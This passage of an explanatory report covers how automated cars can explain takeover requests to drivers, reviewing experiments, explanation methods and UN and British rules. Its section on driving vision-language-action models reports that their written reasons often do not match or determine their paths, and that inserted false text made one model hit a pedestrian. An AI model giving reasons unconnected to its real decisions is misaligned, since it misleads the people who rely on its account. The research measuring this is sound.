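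The car may not be able to explain the scene. Rakotonirainy and colleagues describe systems that assess whether an unfamiliar object is dangerous from its position relative to the car's path, without identifying it. This is enough for the car to brake, but the most it can accurately report may be "unknown object in lane." Rakotonirainy and colleagues treat such objects as a third trigger for explanation.

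A driver looking up from a book may not have had either surprise yet, because they haven't seen the cones. They need to know about the scene first, which is another reason to explain the car's limits before or after the takeover request. Rakotonirainy and colleagues also suggest tracking the driver's gaze. If the car brakes for a pedestrian, an explanation is redundant when the driver has already noticed the pedestrian but may be vital otherwise. However, a glance doesn't prove awareness, so a car that relied on one would sometimes withhold an explanation the driver needed.

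The researchers have proposed a framework but have not yet tested the resulting explanations on users. The framework is still useful because it prompts designers to ask, for any handover, whether the driver is more likely to misunderstand the road or the car.

### Calculating the smallest correction

If the driver misunderstands the car, a computer could in principle work out the smallest correction that would help. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats this as a mathematical problem. Its models list the present situation, the goal and the available actions, with each action's requirements, effects and cost. A plan is a series of actions that reaches the goal, and the best plan has the lowest total cost.

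Let R be the system's model, H the person's model, and P the best plan according to R. The person finds P puzzling if it isn't the best plan according to H. An explanation E is a set of corrections to H that passes this test:

cost of P in (H + E) = lowest cost of any plan in (H + E)

The program looks for the smallest explanation, E, that makes P the best plan under the person's corrected model. It starts from the person's model, applies corrections taken from the system's model, R, and recalculates the best plan until the result is P. Every correction has to agree with R, so the system can't persuade the person with something that its own model contradicts.

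Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that has to carry a block to another place. The robot must tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves, or it may topple over. Its plan is to pick up the block, tuck, move, and put the block down. A person who doesn't know about the risk would leave out the tuck. The smallest explanation is the single fact that moving requires a tucked arm.

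That explanation can stop working if the person learns more. Suppose they find out that moving also requires a lowered body, but don't know that tucking the arm lowers the body too. They will expect a separate crouching step, and the plan will look wrong again. A longer explanation avoids this by stating both that moving requires a lowered body and that tucking the arm lowers it.

At the roadworks, the plan includes something the person has to do, so the explanation has to make taking over look like the best option. Suppose the driver has three options, each with a made-up penalty. Letting the car carry on has a penalty of 0 if it can still steer, taking over has a penalty of 2, and stopping in the lane has a penalty of 10 because another vehicle might hit the car. In the car's model, automatic steering needs lane markings and the markings end at the closure, so the car can't keep steering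 and taking over is the best option left.

| What the driver believes | What the driver expects | Smallest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The car steers by the lines, and the lines continue. | The car carries on. | "Lane markings end ahead." |
| The lines end, but the car follows the vehicle in front. | The car carries on. | "Car can't steer without lane markings." |
| The lines continue, and the car follows the vehicle in front. | The car carries on. | "Markings end. Car can't steer without them." |
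| The lines end and the car needs them, but stopping in the lane is harmless. | The car stops and waits. | "Stopping here is dangerous." |

The original test allows another plan to look just as good as P. In a handover, taking over has to look strictly better than every alternative, because a driver who thinks that carrying on is just as good may go on reading.

The calculation can also bring in the lorry, which a purely causal explanation leaves out. If the safest plan is to take over, brake and then merge, a driver who doesn't know about the lorry will prefer to merge at once. The program would have to add "lorry on left" to the explanation for the braking to make sense to that driver. This works only if the designer includes the driver's manoeuvre after takeover in the plan.

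Computing time is an obstacle. On the researchers' test problems, the exact search took 2 to 19 seconds when the two models differed in three places and 48 to 6,850 seconds when they differed in ten. Computers have improved since 2017, but designers would probably do better to prepare a car's explanations of its known limits in advance.

The method also assumes that people can work out the best plan as well as the program can, which is probably unrealistic for a driver who has seven seconds to take over. There may be several smallest explanations, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people don't value them equally even when they are equivalent in theory.

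### Estimating what the driver believes

A more basic weakness is that the system doesn't have the person's model. Chakraborti and colleagues assume it is available, though they acknowledge that a real robot would have to learn it. For their computational tests, they made the "human" models by randomly deleting parts of the robot's model.

Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, reject modeling the next worker's beliefs for reports that one worker leaves for another. The employer may not yet know who the next worker will be, and that person can't answer questions before the report is due. Any model of their beliefs would be an estimate that nobody could verify. Bishop and colleagues' program instead compares system logs with the outgoing worker's notes, because both can be checked.

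Their objection is weaker for a car the same person drives every day. The car could record which handovers that driver has dealt with, which explanations it has played, and whether the driver took over promptly. But these records would show only what the driver had encountered, and someone who has heard an explanation four times may have been thinking about something else each time.

Another approach is to choose an explanation that works for several possible models, which *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) calls a conformant explanation. "Markings end. Car can't steer without them" would work for the first three drivers in the table. But the message has to be longer when the car can assume less about the driver. This one takes 2.8 seconds to say, compared with 1.6 seconds for "Lane markings end ahead". Adding "Stopping here is dangerous" to cover the fourth driver brings it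 to 4.4 seconds, during which the car travels 122 metres.

It would be better if every driver already knew that the car steers by the lines, because the four-word message would then be enough.

### Teaching the limits one handover at a time

In *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation*, Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a car can teach drivers its limits through repeated handovers. They put 45 people aged 22 to 28 in a simulator of a Level 3 car travelling at 80 km/h. The car could not handle curves with a radius under 230 metres or fog that cut visibility below 40 metres. All participants first read a manual that gave these limits and several others.

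The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 15. Each takeover request came ten seconds before the car reached its limit and was spoken twice. The first group heard only "Take over!" The other two groups also heard what had triggered the request, as in "Thick fog, take over!"

One of the groups with the cue later heard a ten-second reason explanation, starting five seconds after the driver switched the automation back on. After a curve, for example, the car explained that it had difficulty recognising lanes and vehicles in curves with a radius under 230 metres. Drivers in this group switched the automation back on about 35 seconds after taking over, so the explanation began at about 40 seconds. This is roughly when steering settled in the Leeds simulator, and much later than the 14 seconds in the experiment by Körber and colleagues.

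Each participant drove through 13 training situations, and eight of them included a takeover request. Many situations combined fog with a curve, so the cause of a request was not obvious. In thin fog on a sharp curve, for example, the curve triggered the request, but a driver might well have blamed the fog. In the 14th situation, the car approached a sharp curve in clear weather, and the request failed. The automation then shut off, and a driver who did nothing hit the guardrail about 1.5 seconds later.

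Afterwards, participants took a test that listed the 13 training situations and asked whether the car could drive itself in each.

| Result | Request only | Request and cue | Request, cue and later reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median test score (out of 13) | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| Took over before the automation shut off (out of 15) | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Collided (out of 15) | 7 | 6 | 1 |

This is the best evidence so far that explaining handovers can prepare drivers for one that comes without warning. In the last situation, the car gave no alert, but most of the drivers who had heard the reasons for earlier handovers recognised the system's limit themselves. The explanations did not significantly increase the drivers' reported workload.

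The test scores differed significantly between all three groups. A participant who answered "no" to every question would have scored 8, so the first group's median of 9 suggests that many of its members had learned little from the manual or the drive. But everyone took the test after the failed request, and they may have learned something from that too.

The evidence that adding the reason to the cue helps is weaker. In the final situation, drivers who heard both took over significantly earlier than those who heard neither, but not significantly earlier than the cue-only group (p = 0.070). Collisions differed significantly across the three groups (p = 0.044), but a separate comparison of six collisions with one gives p = 0.08. The difference in how many drivers took over before the shut-off, 12 against 5, is more convincing (p = 0.03, uncorrected for multiple comparisons).

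It also isn't clear which part of the explanation helped. It gave a reason, that lanes and vehicles were hard to recognise, but it also stated the exact limit. Drivers heard "230 metres" after each of four curves, and signs in the simulator showed the curvature of the road ahead, so they may have remembered the number and compared it with the sign. Researchers would need another group that heard the limit without the reason to separate these effects.

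Participants had no side task, so they were free to watch the road and read the signs. A driver reading a book might understand the limit and still not see the curve coming. The participants were also young, met the situations in the same order, and finished within one two-hour session, so the experiment can't show whether older drivers would learn as much or whether anyone would remember what they had learned a month later.

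### Feeling informed and being informed

The drivers in Körber and colleagues' experiment felt they understood the system better, but Matsuo and colleagues point out that the researchers did not check whether that understanding was correct.

People often overestimate how well they understand machines. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and locks, then to explain in writing how the devices worked. People rated their understanding lower after trying. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Drivers rarely have to explain how their car steers, so they could keep the illusion for years. An explanation that people rate as clear or satisfying may only strengthen this illusion.

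Asking whether the car could handle a particular curve in thin fog is a much better check, because the answer can be wrong. But people may know the answer without being able to use it, like the pilots with inert knowledge. In Matsuo and colleagues' experiment, the group that heard only the cue had a median score of 12 out of 13, yet ten of those 15 drivers failed to take over before the automation shut off. Designers should therefore test explanations with a simulated failure as well as a questionnaire.

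### Manuals, training and reminders

Teaching drivers beforehand has had mixed results. Matsuo and colleagues cite one study in which a manual did not help drivers decide correctly whether to take over. In another, by Zhou and colleagues, instruction about the system's limits made drivers faster and more successful at their first takeover. Ebnali and colleagues found that video and simulator training both improved takeovers, and that people trained in the simulator were better at judging whether they needed to take over. According to Matsuo and colleagues, both of these studies suggest that what drivers learn fades after a few takeover requests.

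An explanation after each handover reminds the driver of a limit while the experience is fresh, but it covers only the limits that the driver encounters. Someone who drives through thick fog once a year would get only one explanation about fog a year, and might experience a failed takeover request before receiving the first one. Drivers still need training beforehand on rare and dangerous limits, preferably in a simulator. Sarter and Woods made the same argument for pilots, whose automation works well in routine flight but causes trouble in situations that each pilot seldom encounters.

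Reminders about common limits should become less frequent. Rakotonirainy and colleagues argue that drivers stop needing an explanation for behaviour they have seen many times, and that repeating it adds unnecessary mental work. A car could stop giving the reason after a driver has handled several similar handovers well, and start again after a long gap or a late response. It would also need to explain any software update that changed its limits, because an update can make even a well-taught driver's mental model wrong.

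## Can the system produce a true explanation in time?

Every second the car takes to prepare a message leaves the driver less time to respond, so the message should be ready when the takeover request sounds. By then the software has to detect that a limit is near, find the cause, choose what to mention and put it into words. Researchers have proposed methods for each step, though several have not been implemented.

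The explanation should also be faithful, meaning that it gives the actual cause of the handover. "Roadworks ahead" sounds plausible whenever cones are in view, but it is faithful only if the roadworks triggered the request.

### Detecting the limit and deriving the cause

The simplest detector compares the map and the sensor readings with a list of operating limits. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) also describes monitors for problems nobody listed in advance. Some check the car's planned path against the predicted movement of nearby vehicles. Others use an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild ordinary road images. If it rebuilds the current image badly, the scene is probably unlike the images it was trained on.

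The choice of detector affects how much the car can explain. A rule about lane markings identifies the cause when it is triggered, but a detector that reacts to a badly reconstructed image supports only a vague message such as "unfamiliar road".

Wiehr and colleagues propose detecting limits earlier through automated planning, in which a program works out sequences of actions from a simplified description of the road, weather and traffic. The description must include what each action requires. If automatic steering requires lane markings and the map shows a stretch without them, the program can predict the handover long before the sensors detect the cones.

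Their architecture then finds the cause with description logic, a formal language for defining categories and the relations between them. For the roadworks, the car might store three statements:

- Automatic steering needs lane markings.
- A stretch of road is outside the operating limits if it lacks something automatic steering needs.
- The stretch ahead has no lane markings.

A reasoning program can conclude that the stretch ahead is outside the limits and find the smallest set of statements that supports this conclusion. Here it needs all three statements. It leaves out the car's speed and the lorry because the conclusion follows without them. A language generator then turns the result into "Lane markings end ahead."

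The conclusion follows logically from the statements, but the statements can be false. If low sun hides the markings from the camera, the third statement is wrong and so is the explanation. A designer could avoid this by storing what the camera detected, so that the message becomes "Can't see lane markings," which is true whether the markings are missing or the sun is in the way.

Wiehr and colleagues' experiment did not test this architecture, since the drivers heard messages that the researchers had prepared.

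### Simulating what could go wrong

*Automated Failure-Mode Clustering and Labeling for Informed Car-To-Driver Handover in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes, 2020) proposes a program that simulates the next stretch of driving many times with randomly chosen control inputs and scores how well each simulation went. A statistical procedure groups simulations with similar scores, and each group's share of the simulations gives the group's probability. If a group is likely enough and its average score is low enough, the program treats it as a type of failure. It then searches for the shortest combination of ready-made descriptions, such as "closed lane" or "lorry on left", that fits the group.

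Suppose 750 of 1,000 simulations end well, 200 end in a collision with the cones and 50 end in a collision with the lorry. The driver would benefit from separate labels for the two dangers. But if both collisions get the same score, the program will group them under one label. Designers would therefore need to group failures by what happened as well as by how bad it was.

Tabrez and colleagues proposed simulator experiments to compare a general alarm with messages naming the object, its direction or both. They predicted that a short phrase giving both would work better than a full sentence, but reported no results.

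### Replaying the scene with changes

A car can also look for the cause of an action by simulating what would have happened if something had been different. *Building Trustworthy Human-Centric Autonomous Systems Via Explanations* (Gyevnar, 2024) describes a program called CEMA that returns the scene to a moment before the action, simulates many variations, and measures how strongly each feature correlates with the action.

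Suppose the car hands over at the roadworks while the sun is low. The program goes back ten seconds and changes one thing at a time. The results depend on what really caused the handover:

| Change | If missing markings were the cause | If a blinded camera was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | Hands over | Hands over |
| Lane markings restored | Keeps driving | Hands over |
| Sun higher in the sky | Hands over | Keeps driving |
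| Lorry removed | Hands over | Hands over |

The second and third replays distinguish the two causes, even though "roadworks ahead" would have sounded right in both cases.

CEMA uses many replays because traffic is unpredictable. Imagine 100 replays, half of them with lane markings. The car hands over in 48 of the 50 without markings and in 2 of the 50 with them. The correlation between missing markings and handover is then:

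(48 × 48 − 2 × 2) / (50 × 50) = 0.92

If the car hands over equally often with and without the lorry, the lorry's correlation with the handover is zero. CEMA would rank the markings first and leave out the lorry, although the driver needs to know about it.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to include the lorry again. It calls an object dormant if it isn't affecting the car now but could do so within half a second by making one physically possible movement. A lorry alongside could qualify because it might move over, while a van parked well away from the road would not. The classification is still hard to automate. In the study, an AI model drew up the causal relations in 3,189 driving scenes, and human reviewers had to correct 46 percent of them.

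Gyevnar tested CEMA in four driving scenarios, and it found the correct causes in all of them, even with many irrelevant vehicles nearby. In a study, 200 people rated its explanations at least as correct and relevant as those written by other people. The scenario results are better evidence of faithfulness, because people can only rate whether an explanation sounds right.

The method needs a realistic simulator and a way to rerun the car's own decisions. A simulator that gives the planning software only a list of objects, without camera images, would not reproduce the glare and so would miss the blinded camera. The replays also take time, so they are better suited to a mapped closure several kilometres away, or to an explanation after the handover, than to cones that appear at 100 metres.

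### Tracing the cause through several components

Most explanation methods deal with one piece of software, but a car has many. At the roadworks, an explanation of the planner alone might be "no safe path found". This is true but of little use, because the cause lies in another component.

Winikoff, in *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, proposes giving each component its own log and its own explainer. The explainers can refer to one another, so an explanation can trace a problem from the planner to the steering software, which had no lane-marking data, and then to the camera, which was affected by glare. The user uses a single interface that tracks what they already know and omits it from the explanation.

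Winikoff imagines an investigator questioning a car that has hit a pedestrian. The first answer is that the car couldn't stop because another vehicle was close behind. Further questions reveal that the image software had failed to recognise the pedestrian as human because of the packages they were carrying. A driver in a seven-second handover doesn't have time for this exchange, so the car would have to trace the cause itself and choose one level of explanation to report. "Sun glare", for example, is probably more useful to the driver than either "no safe path" or the camera's raw readings.

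The proposal leaves difficult engineering problems open. Several components may have contributed to one decision, so it may be unclear which explainer the interface should use. Explaining why the car didn't do something else also requires logging the alternatives the software evaluated, which could take a lot of storage.

### Putting the cause into words

The car can save time if engineers prepare the explanations before anyone drives it. Schwammberger, Rakow and colleagues, in *Explain It for Safety*, describe an "explanation model", a tree that links each action to the combinations of conditions that can cause it. While driving, the car monitors the situation, analyses whether someone needs an explanation, looks up the matching branch and translates it for the listener. For the roadworks, the branch might be:

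handover because (lane closed and no lane markings)

The lookup should be fast, but engineers have to revise the tree whenever a software update changes the car's behaviour. Schwammberger and colleagues proposed the process but did not test it on drivers.

Explanations of ordinary driving seem regular enough to prepare as templates. In *X-Blocks*, Zadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted explanations that people had written for a large collection of driving videos into 32 kinds of situation, and found that people reused a limited set of grammatical patterns. A car could store similar patterns and fill in the details, as in "[cause] ahead, [vehicle] on [side]".

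### When one network does the driving

Producing a true explanation in time is easier when the car's software has separate parts that output recognisable results, such as "cone" or "lane edge". Yu and colleagues report that the industry is moving towards end-to-end models, which turn camera images and other data directly into a path for the car. These models' internal workings aren't expressed in terms of lanes, vehicles or rules, so an engineer can't find an entry for "lane markings missing" in the log, and description logic has no statements to work with.

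Replaying the scene is still possible, since it needs only the model's inputs and outputs, but the changes have to be made to the camera images. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) used image-editing software to remove objects and their shadows and reflections from recorded drives. People had to check the objects' outlines and correct them by hand, so a car couldn't yet do the same during a handover.

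Newer vision-language-action models take in camera images and produce both a path and a written reason, such as "Nudge left due to the construction cones". That reason could serve as the explanation if it is faithful. But a model can produce the text and the path from the same images without using the text to choose the path, so the reason may not be faithful.

### Is the written reasoning faithful?

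Researchers test this by changing the text and checking whether the path changes too. Manalu and colleagues rewrote the reasoning of four models to state a different manoeuvre, measured how far the path moved, and subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase. In Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from Nvidia, the path moved by an average of 0.64 metres. Blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres. In ORION, another model, changing the stated manoeuvre had no more effect than the paraphrase.

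Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, found that ORION's text usually matched its driving but didn't determine it. When they took reasoning that made the model brake and shuffled its words into nonsense, the effect was almost the same. Repeating the word "depicts" made the model brake even more. Someone comparing ORION's reasons with its driving would have judged the reasons faithful, because both responded to the same road.

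Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of its text. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted reasoning about a car ahead on an empty road, the model travelled 20.1 metres less over 5.9 seconds. This kind of faithfulness means that false reasoning can cause bad driving. When the researchers inserted text stating that the road was clear, the model hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, although it had always stopped without the inserted text. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane.

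The two studies seem to disagree about how much Alpamayo 1.5 depends on its reasoning, but they tested it differently. Nguyen and colleagues used a simulator unlike the model's training data, which probably made the model rely less on the images and more on the text. They therefore treat the effects they measured as an upper limit. Manalu and colleagues used recordings of real drives and compared the influence of the text with that of the whole camera input. Together, the results suggest that the text influences the path, but much less than the images do in ordinary driving.

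Manalu and colleagues also checked whether a model's path ended on the same side as the left or right move stated in its reasoning. For Alpamayo 1.5, it did in only 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance. For a third model, AutoVLA, it did in 187 of 202 scenes from another data set. The Alpamayo figure may understate the agreement, because a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend can still finish to the right of where it started.

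Yu and colleagues checked 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5 by hand, taking the road's shape into account. They rejected a third of the written reasons, mostly because the reasons included details the images didn't support, such as a vehicle ahead that was really in the next lane. Of the remaining 100 reasons, 26 didn't match the path, which left only 74 outputs with an acceptable reason and a path that followed it. For lane keeping, 61 of 75 reasons were acceptable, but for lane changes, which the roadworks require, only 16 of 42 were. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so these rates don't describe everyday driving.

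Models struggle to understand causes even when they only have to answer questions. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu and colleagues tested 13 models, ten of them built for driving. The best answered 70.6 percent of causal questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. The researchers found no significant relationship between how well a model answered and how well it predicted the right path, so good answers can't be taken as a sign of good driving.

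Developers can train a model to give faithful explanations. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes training a driving model on about 100,000 scenes, with a reward that combines path accuracy and a faithfulness score from a second model. But long written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving, so developers also face pressure to use faster models. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that these models may keep the driving improvements that came from reasoning but lose the faithful reasoning itself.

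### What wrong explanations do to reliance

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people videos of an automated car driving correctly in situations such as avoiding a pedestrian. Each person saw the same drive with three different explanations. One was correct, one gave the right action but the wrong reason, and one got both wrong. For example, when the car braked for a pedestrian, the second explanation was that it had braked for a cyclist, and the third was that it was merging right.

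| Response | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

People lost confidence in the driving even though it was identical in every version. When an explanation got both the action and the reason wrong, confidence was lower if the stated action would have caused a crash.

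These are the opinions of viewers with an average age of 23.6, none of whom had to take over. They could also compare the explanation with the road, which made the errors easy to spot. A driver looking up from a book can't do that straight away. Kaufman and colleagues cite other research in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system.

In a handover, an error in the explanation is probably more dangerous if the driver doesn't notice it than if it is obvious. A driver who is told the problem was roadworks, when it was low sun, learns the wrong thing about the car's limits. An obvious error could also do harm, because a driver who has noticed a false explanation may dismiss a correct warning about a lorry.

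### Fixed messages or generated ones

A fixed message is quick to deliver, and engineers can check every version before the car goes on sale. Suppose a handover has 12 possible causes, and the message can also include one of four kinds of vehicle in one of three positions, or no vehicle. That makes 12 × 13 = 156 messages, few enough to test individually for wording, length and translation. But fixed messages are coarse, so a mattress on the road might produce the same "Obstacle ahead" message as a fallen tree.

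A generated message could mention the mattress, but the model needs time to write it, and nobody can check it in advance. Given the error rates in Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning, a generated reason isn't yet reliable enough for a driver who has seven seconds and can't verify it.

For an urgent request, it is better to use a fixed message template filled in from the detector that triggered the handover. This can work even if an end-to-end model does the driving, as long as a simpler monitor decides when to hand over. The monitor's record then gives the real cause of the request, regardless of why the driving model chose its path. If the monitor can report only that the scene is unfamiliar, the message should state that.

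Generated explanations are better suited to the period after the driver has settled back into driving, or to long before a planned handover. The car would then have time to check the text against its logs and remove any claim the logs don't support.

### When the system doesn't detect its own failure

Every method so far depends on the car detecting a problem, so none helps in a silent handover, such as when the software mistakes the cones for the edge of the lane. Wiehr and colleagues cite tests by Germany's Federal Office for Motor Vehicles, which criticised Tesla's Autopilot for giving no notification or explanation in a highly critical situation.

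*From Awareness to Intent*, the April 2026 simulator study of continuous displays, tested whether drivers could spot such failures for themselves. The 48 participants were aged 23 to 42 and supervised a Level 2 car in a city. One group had no display, one saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, one saw a green line showing the car's planned path, and one saw both. Half of each group drove by day and half at night.

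Each driver met six failures, all without an alarm. Three involved visible hazards, such as roadworks, and three involved hidden ones, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car. The display still showed what the software had detected or planned, so the hazard had no box around it, or the green line ran straight through it.

Drivers took over successfully in 186 of the 218 events in the published counts, and the average lead time was only 1.1 seconds. Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their situation awareness 0.61 points higher than drivers with no display (ratings ranged from 2.3 to 7). They also rated it 0.45 points higher than drivers who saw both the boxes and the path, perhaps because the combined display was too cluttered.

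No display had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over successfully, but the analysis found an indirect effect, in which displays were associated with higher awareness, which was associated with more successful takeovers. This is a plausible account of how a display would help, but the drivers rated their awareness after each event. Someone who had just avoided a pedestrian might well remember having been more aware than someone who had just hit one.

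Lighting and visibility had clearer effects. Takeovers came 0.59 seconds later at night, and drivers had 1.06 seconds more to spare when the hazard was visible. Awareness ratings were 0.25 points lower at night, although the researchers suggest that people were more vigilant in the dark.

The trust results are a reason for caution about showing the planned path. In a drive where the car failed six times, trust was 15.5 points higher among drivers who saw the path alone than among those with no display, and 20.8 points higher among those who saw both the path and boxes. Boxes alone raised awareness without significantly raising trust, which makes them the more promising display. However, the comparison needs repeating because there were only six drivers for each combination of display and lighting.

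The drivers had also practised with a failure beforehand, and their job was to watch the road. A Level 3 driver wouldn't have either advantage. A display can't help a driver who is reading, so a Level 3 car needs a second system to check the first.

Yu and colleagues tested one such check, which compares a driving model's written reason with its path. Among the 100 outputs with acceptable reasons, nine paths were unsafe, and seven of those didn't match the reason given. Their best monitor flagged most of the unsafe mismatches, but false alarms were common. It would also miss the mistake about the cones, because the written reason, "keep to the lane", would match a path that followed the false lane edge.

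A separate source of information, such as a map or a second sensor with its own software, would be more likely to expose the error. The car might not be able to determine which source was wrong, but its request could still include a truthful message, such as "Lane position uncertain."

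## What does the law expect of the person who takes over, and what must they be told?

Vehicle regulations set out what a carmaker has to build, including how the takeover request looks and sounds, while traffic law covers what the driver has to do when the request comes. The main UN, British and German rules require the car to alert the driver in good time, but none requires it to explain why it is handing over. Aviation rules come much closer to requiring a reason.

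### The takeover request under UN Regulation 157

The most detailed rules for Level 3 cars are in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). It covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty register lists 57 parties to it. Carmakers must meet it to get a system approved, while national law sets drivers' duties.

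When the car must issue a takeover request depends on whether the event is planned. For a planned event, which is known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the request early enough that its fallback manoeuvre will stop it before that point if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. The regulation's examples of unplanned events include road construction and missing lane markings, so cones that workers put out this morning qualify. A closure already on the car's map would presumably count as planned.

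Once the request starts, events follow this sequence:

| Time after the request | Distance at 100 km/h | What the car does if the driver doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | Gives a visual signal plus a sound, a vibration or both, and stops any entertainment on its own screens |
| 4 s at the latest | 111 m | Makes the request stronger and adds something the driver can feel |
| 10 s at the earliest | 278 m | Starts the fallback manoeuvre and switches on the hazard lights |
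| About 17 s | 374 m | Comes to a standstill |

The last row is calculated for a car travelling at 100 km/h, which covers 278 metres in the first ten seconds. During the fallback manoeuvre, the car should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s², and at that rate it needs about 7 more seconds and 96 more metres to stop. It would therefore have to announce a mapped closure at least 374 metres ahead, unless it slows down while it waits for the driver, which the regulation allows.

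This sequence leaves time for a six-word trigger cue, which the car could finish before the stronger warning starts. A longer message might overlap with that warning.

Unplanned events can leave much less time. A car approved for 100 km/h only has to detect things 90 metres ahead, a distance it covers in 3.2 seconds at that speed. If the cones come into view at that point, the car can't hold its speed for ten seconds while the driver puts the book down. It has to keep driving safely during the request, so it would need to brake immediately, at about 4.3 m/s², to stop short of the cones. The car must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting the fallback manoeuvre, but the hazard may be much less than ten seconds away. After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre at once.

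### What the driver sees, and what the car keeps to itself

The regulation requires the car to tell the driver "in an intuitive and unambiguous way" to take over. The instruction has to include a picture of hands and a steering wheel, or an equally clear design. Explanatory text is optional, so a car that shows the picture, beeps and vibrates the seat can comply without mentioning the roadworks.

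The car does have to record a cause. Its data store assigns each request to one of eight categories:

- a planned event
- an unplanned event
- a driver who seems unavailable, for example because their eyes are closed
- a driver who has left the seat or unfastened the belt
- a system failure
- pressure on the brake
- pressure on the accelerator
- use of the indicator

The carmaker must also declare in advance the types of situation in which the car will hand over control. So the system already sorts its requests by cause, though coarsely, since roadworks, fog and missing markings all count as unplanned events.

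Some of these causes are inside the car. A driver who closes their eyes for too long and then gets a request to take over with no reason given may search the road for a hazard that doesn't exist. The regulation partly avoids this problem for seat belts by letting the car use the ordinary belt reminder as the sound for the request, so the driver can recognize the cause without words.

If the driver responds to the request by taking hold of the wheel, the regulation also requires the car to confirm that they are attentive before it switches the automation off. The driver counts as attentive if they look mainly at the road ahead, look at the mirrors, or turn their head towards the driving task. This check measures where the driver is looking, so a driver who has looked at the road for one second will pass it long before they know where the other vehicles are. Drivers can also switch the automation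 off by steering firmly enough while holding the wheel.

Another rule helps drivers with a wrong mental model. When the automation switches off, the car must not switch to a lesser mode that continuously steers or controls speed. It may give some corrective steering while the driver gets used to steering again, but this support has to fade. A driver who merges past the cones expecting the car to keep steering will at least find out quickly that it doesn't.

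### The next UN regulation

The UN's vehicle standards forum approved a broader regulation for automated driving systems in June, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). It is not yet in force. According to a United Nations treaty notice (2026) dated 30 July, the regulation, provisionally number 185, will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object by the end of January 2027.

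The new rules cover Level 3 and above, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A carmaker will have to present a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, showing that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The safety case must also cover transfers of control. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) quotes meeting records in which the drafters explain that they rely more on the safety case and on monitoring cars in use than on pass-or-fail tests.

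A parallel text exists for countries such as the United States and China, which don't automatically apply UN regulations. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft of this text set no numerical performance requirements. The draft did require immediate feedback on whether the driver's attempt to switch on a feature had worked. That would prevent one dangerous kind of mode confusion, in which a driver starts reading because they wrongly believe the car is driving itself.

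In a safety case, a carmaker could use experiments like those of Matsuo and colleagues to argue that trigger cues and later reasons make its handovers safer, but it could equally argue that a bare alert is good enough. Regulation 157 at least sets a minimum that every carmaker has to meet, but that minimum may not last for new models. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 once they have approval under the new rules.

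### Britain: protection that ends with a deadline

The British *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls the person in the driver's seat the "user-in-charge" while the car drives itself. If a car needs to be able to hand over, section 7 tells the government to set approval conditions that achieve five things, as far as is reasonably practicable:

- Anyone who might legally be the user-in-charge can perceive the request, including disabled people.
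- The period for taking over is long enough to prepare and then take control.
- The car goes on driving itself safely and legally during that period.
- The car gives another alert when the period ends.
- The car deals safely with a person who hasn't taken over by then.

The Act doesn't specify a number of seconds or require a reason, although the detailed conditions could add either. The reference to disabled people is relevant to how a car should deliver an explanation. A deaf driver might perceive the request through a vibrating seat but miss a trigger cue that the car only speaks. The Act would protect that driver's access to the request but not to the cue.

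Under Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), a user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives. This immunity doesn't cover the person's own condition or qualifications, so they must still be sober and licensed. They lose the immunity if they deliberately interfere with the car's equipment so that the car drives itself where it isn't authorised to.

After a takeover request, the immunity can end in two ways. Suppose the period for taking over is ten seconds. A driver who does nothing keeps the immunity for ten seconds and then loses it, unless the offence happens because the car failed to deal safely with their inaction. A driver who takes the wheel after three seconds loses it at that moment, because a user-in-charge is by definition someone who isn't controlling the car. They then have the ordinary duties of a driver, even though they may need several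 more seconds to work out where nearby vehicles are.

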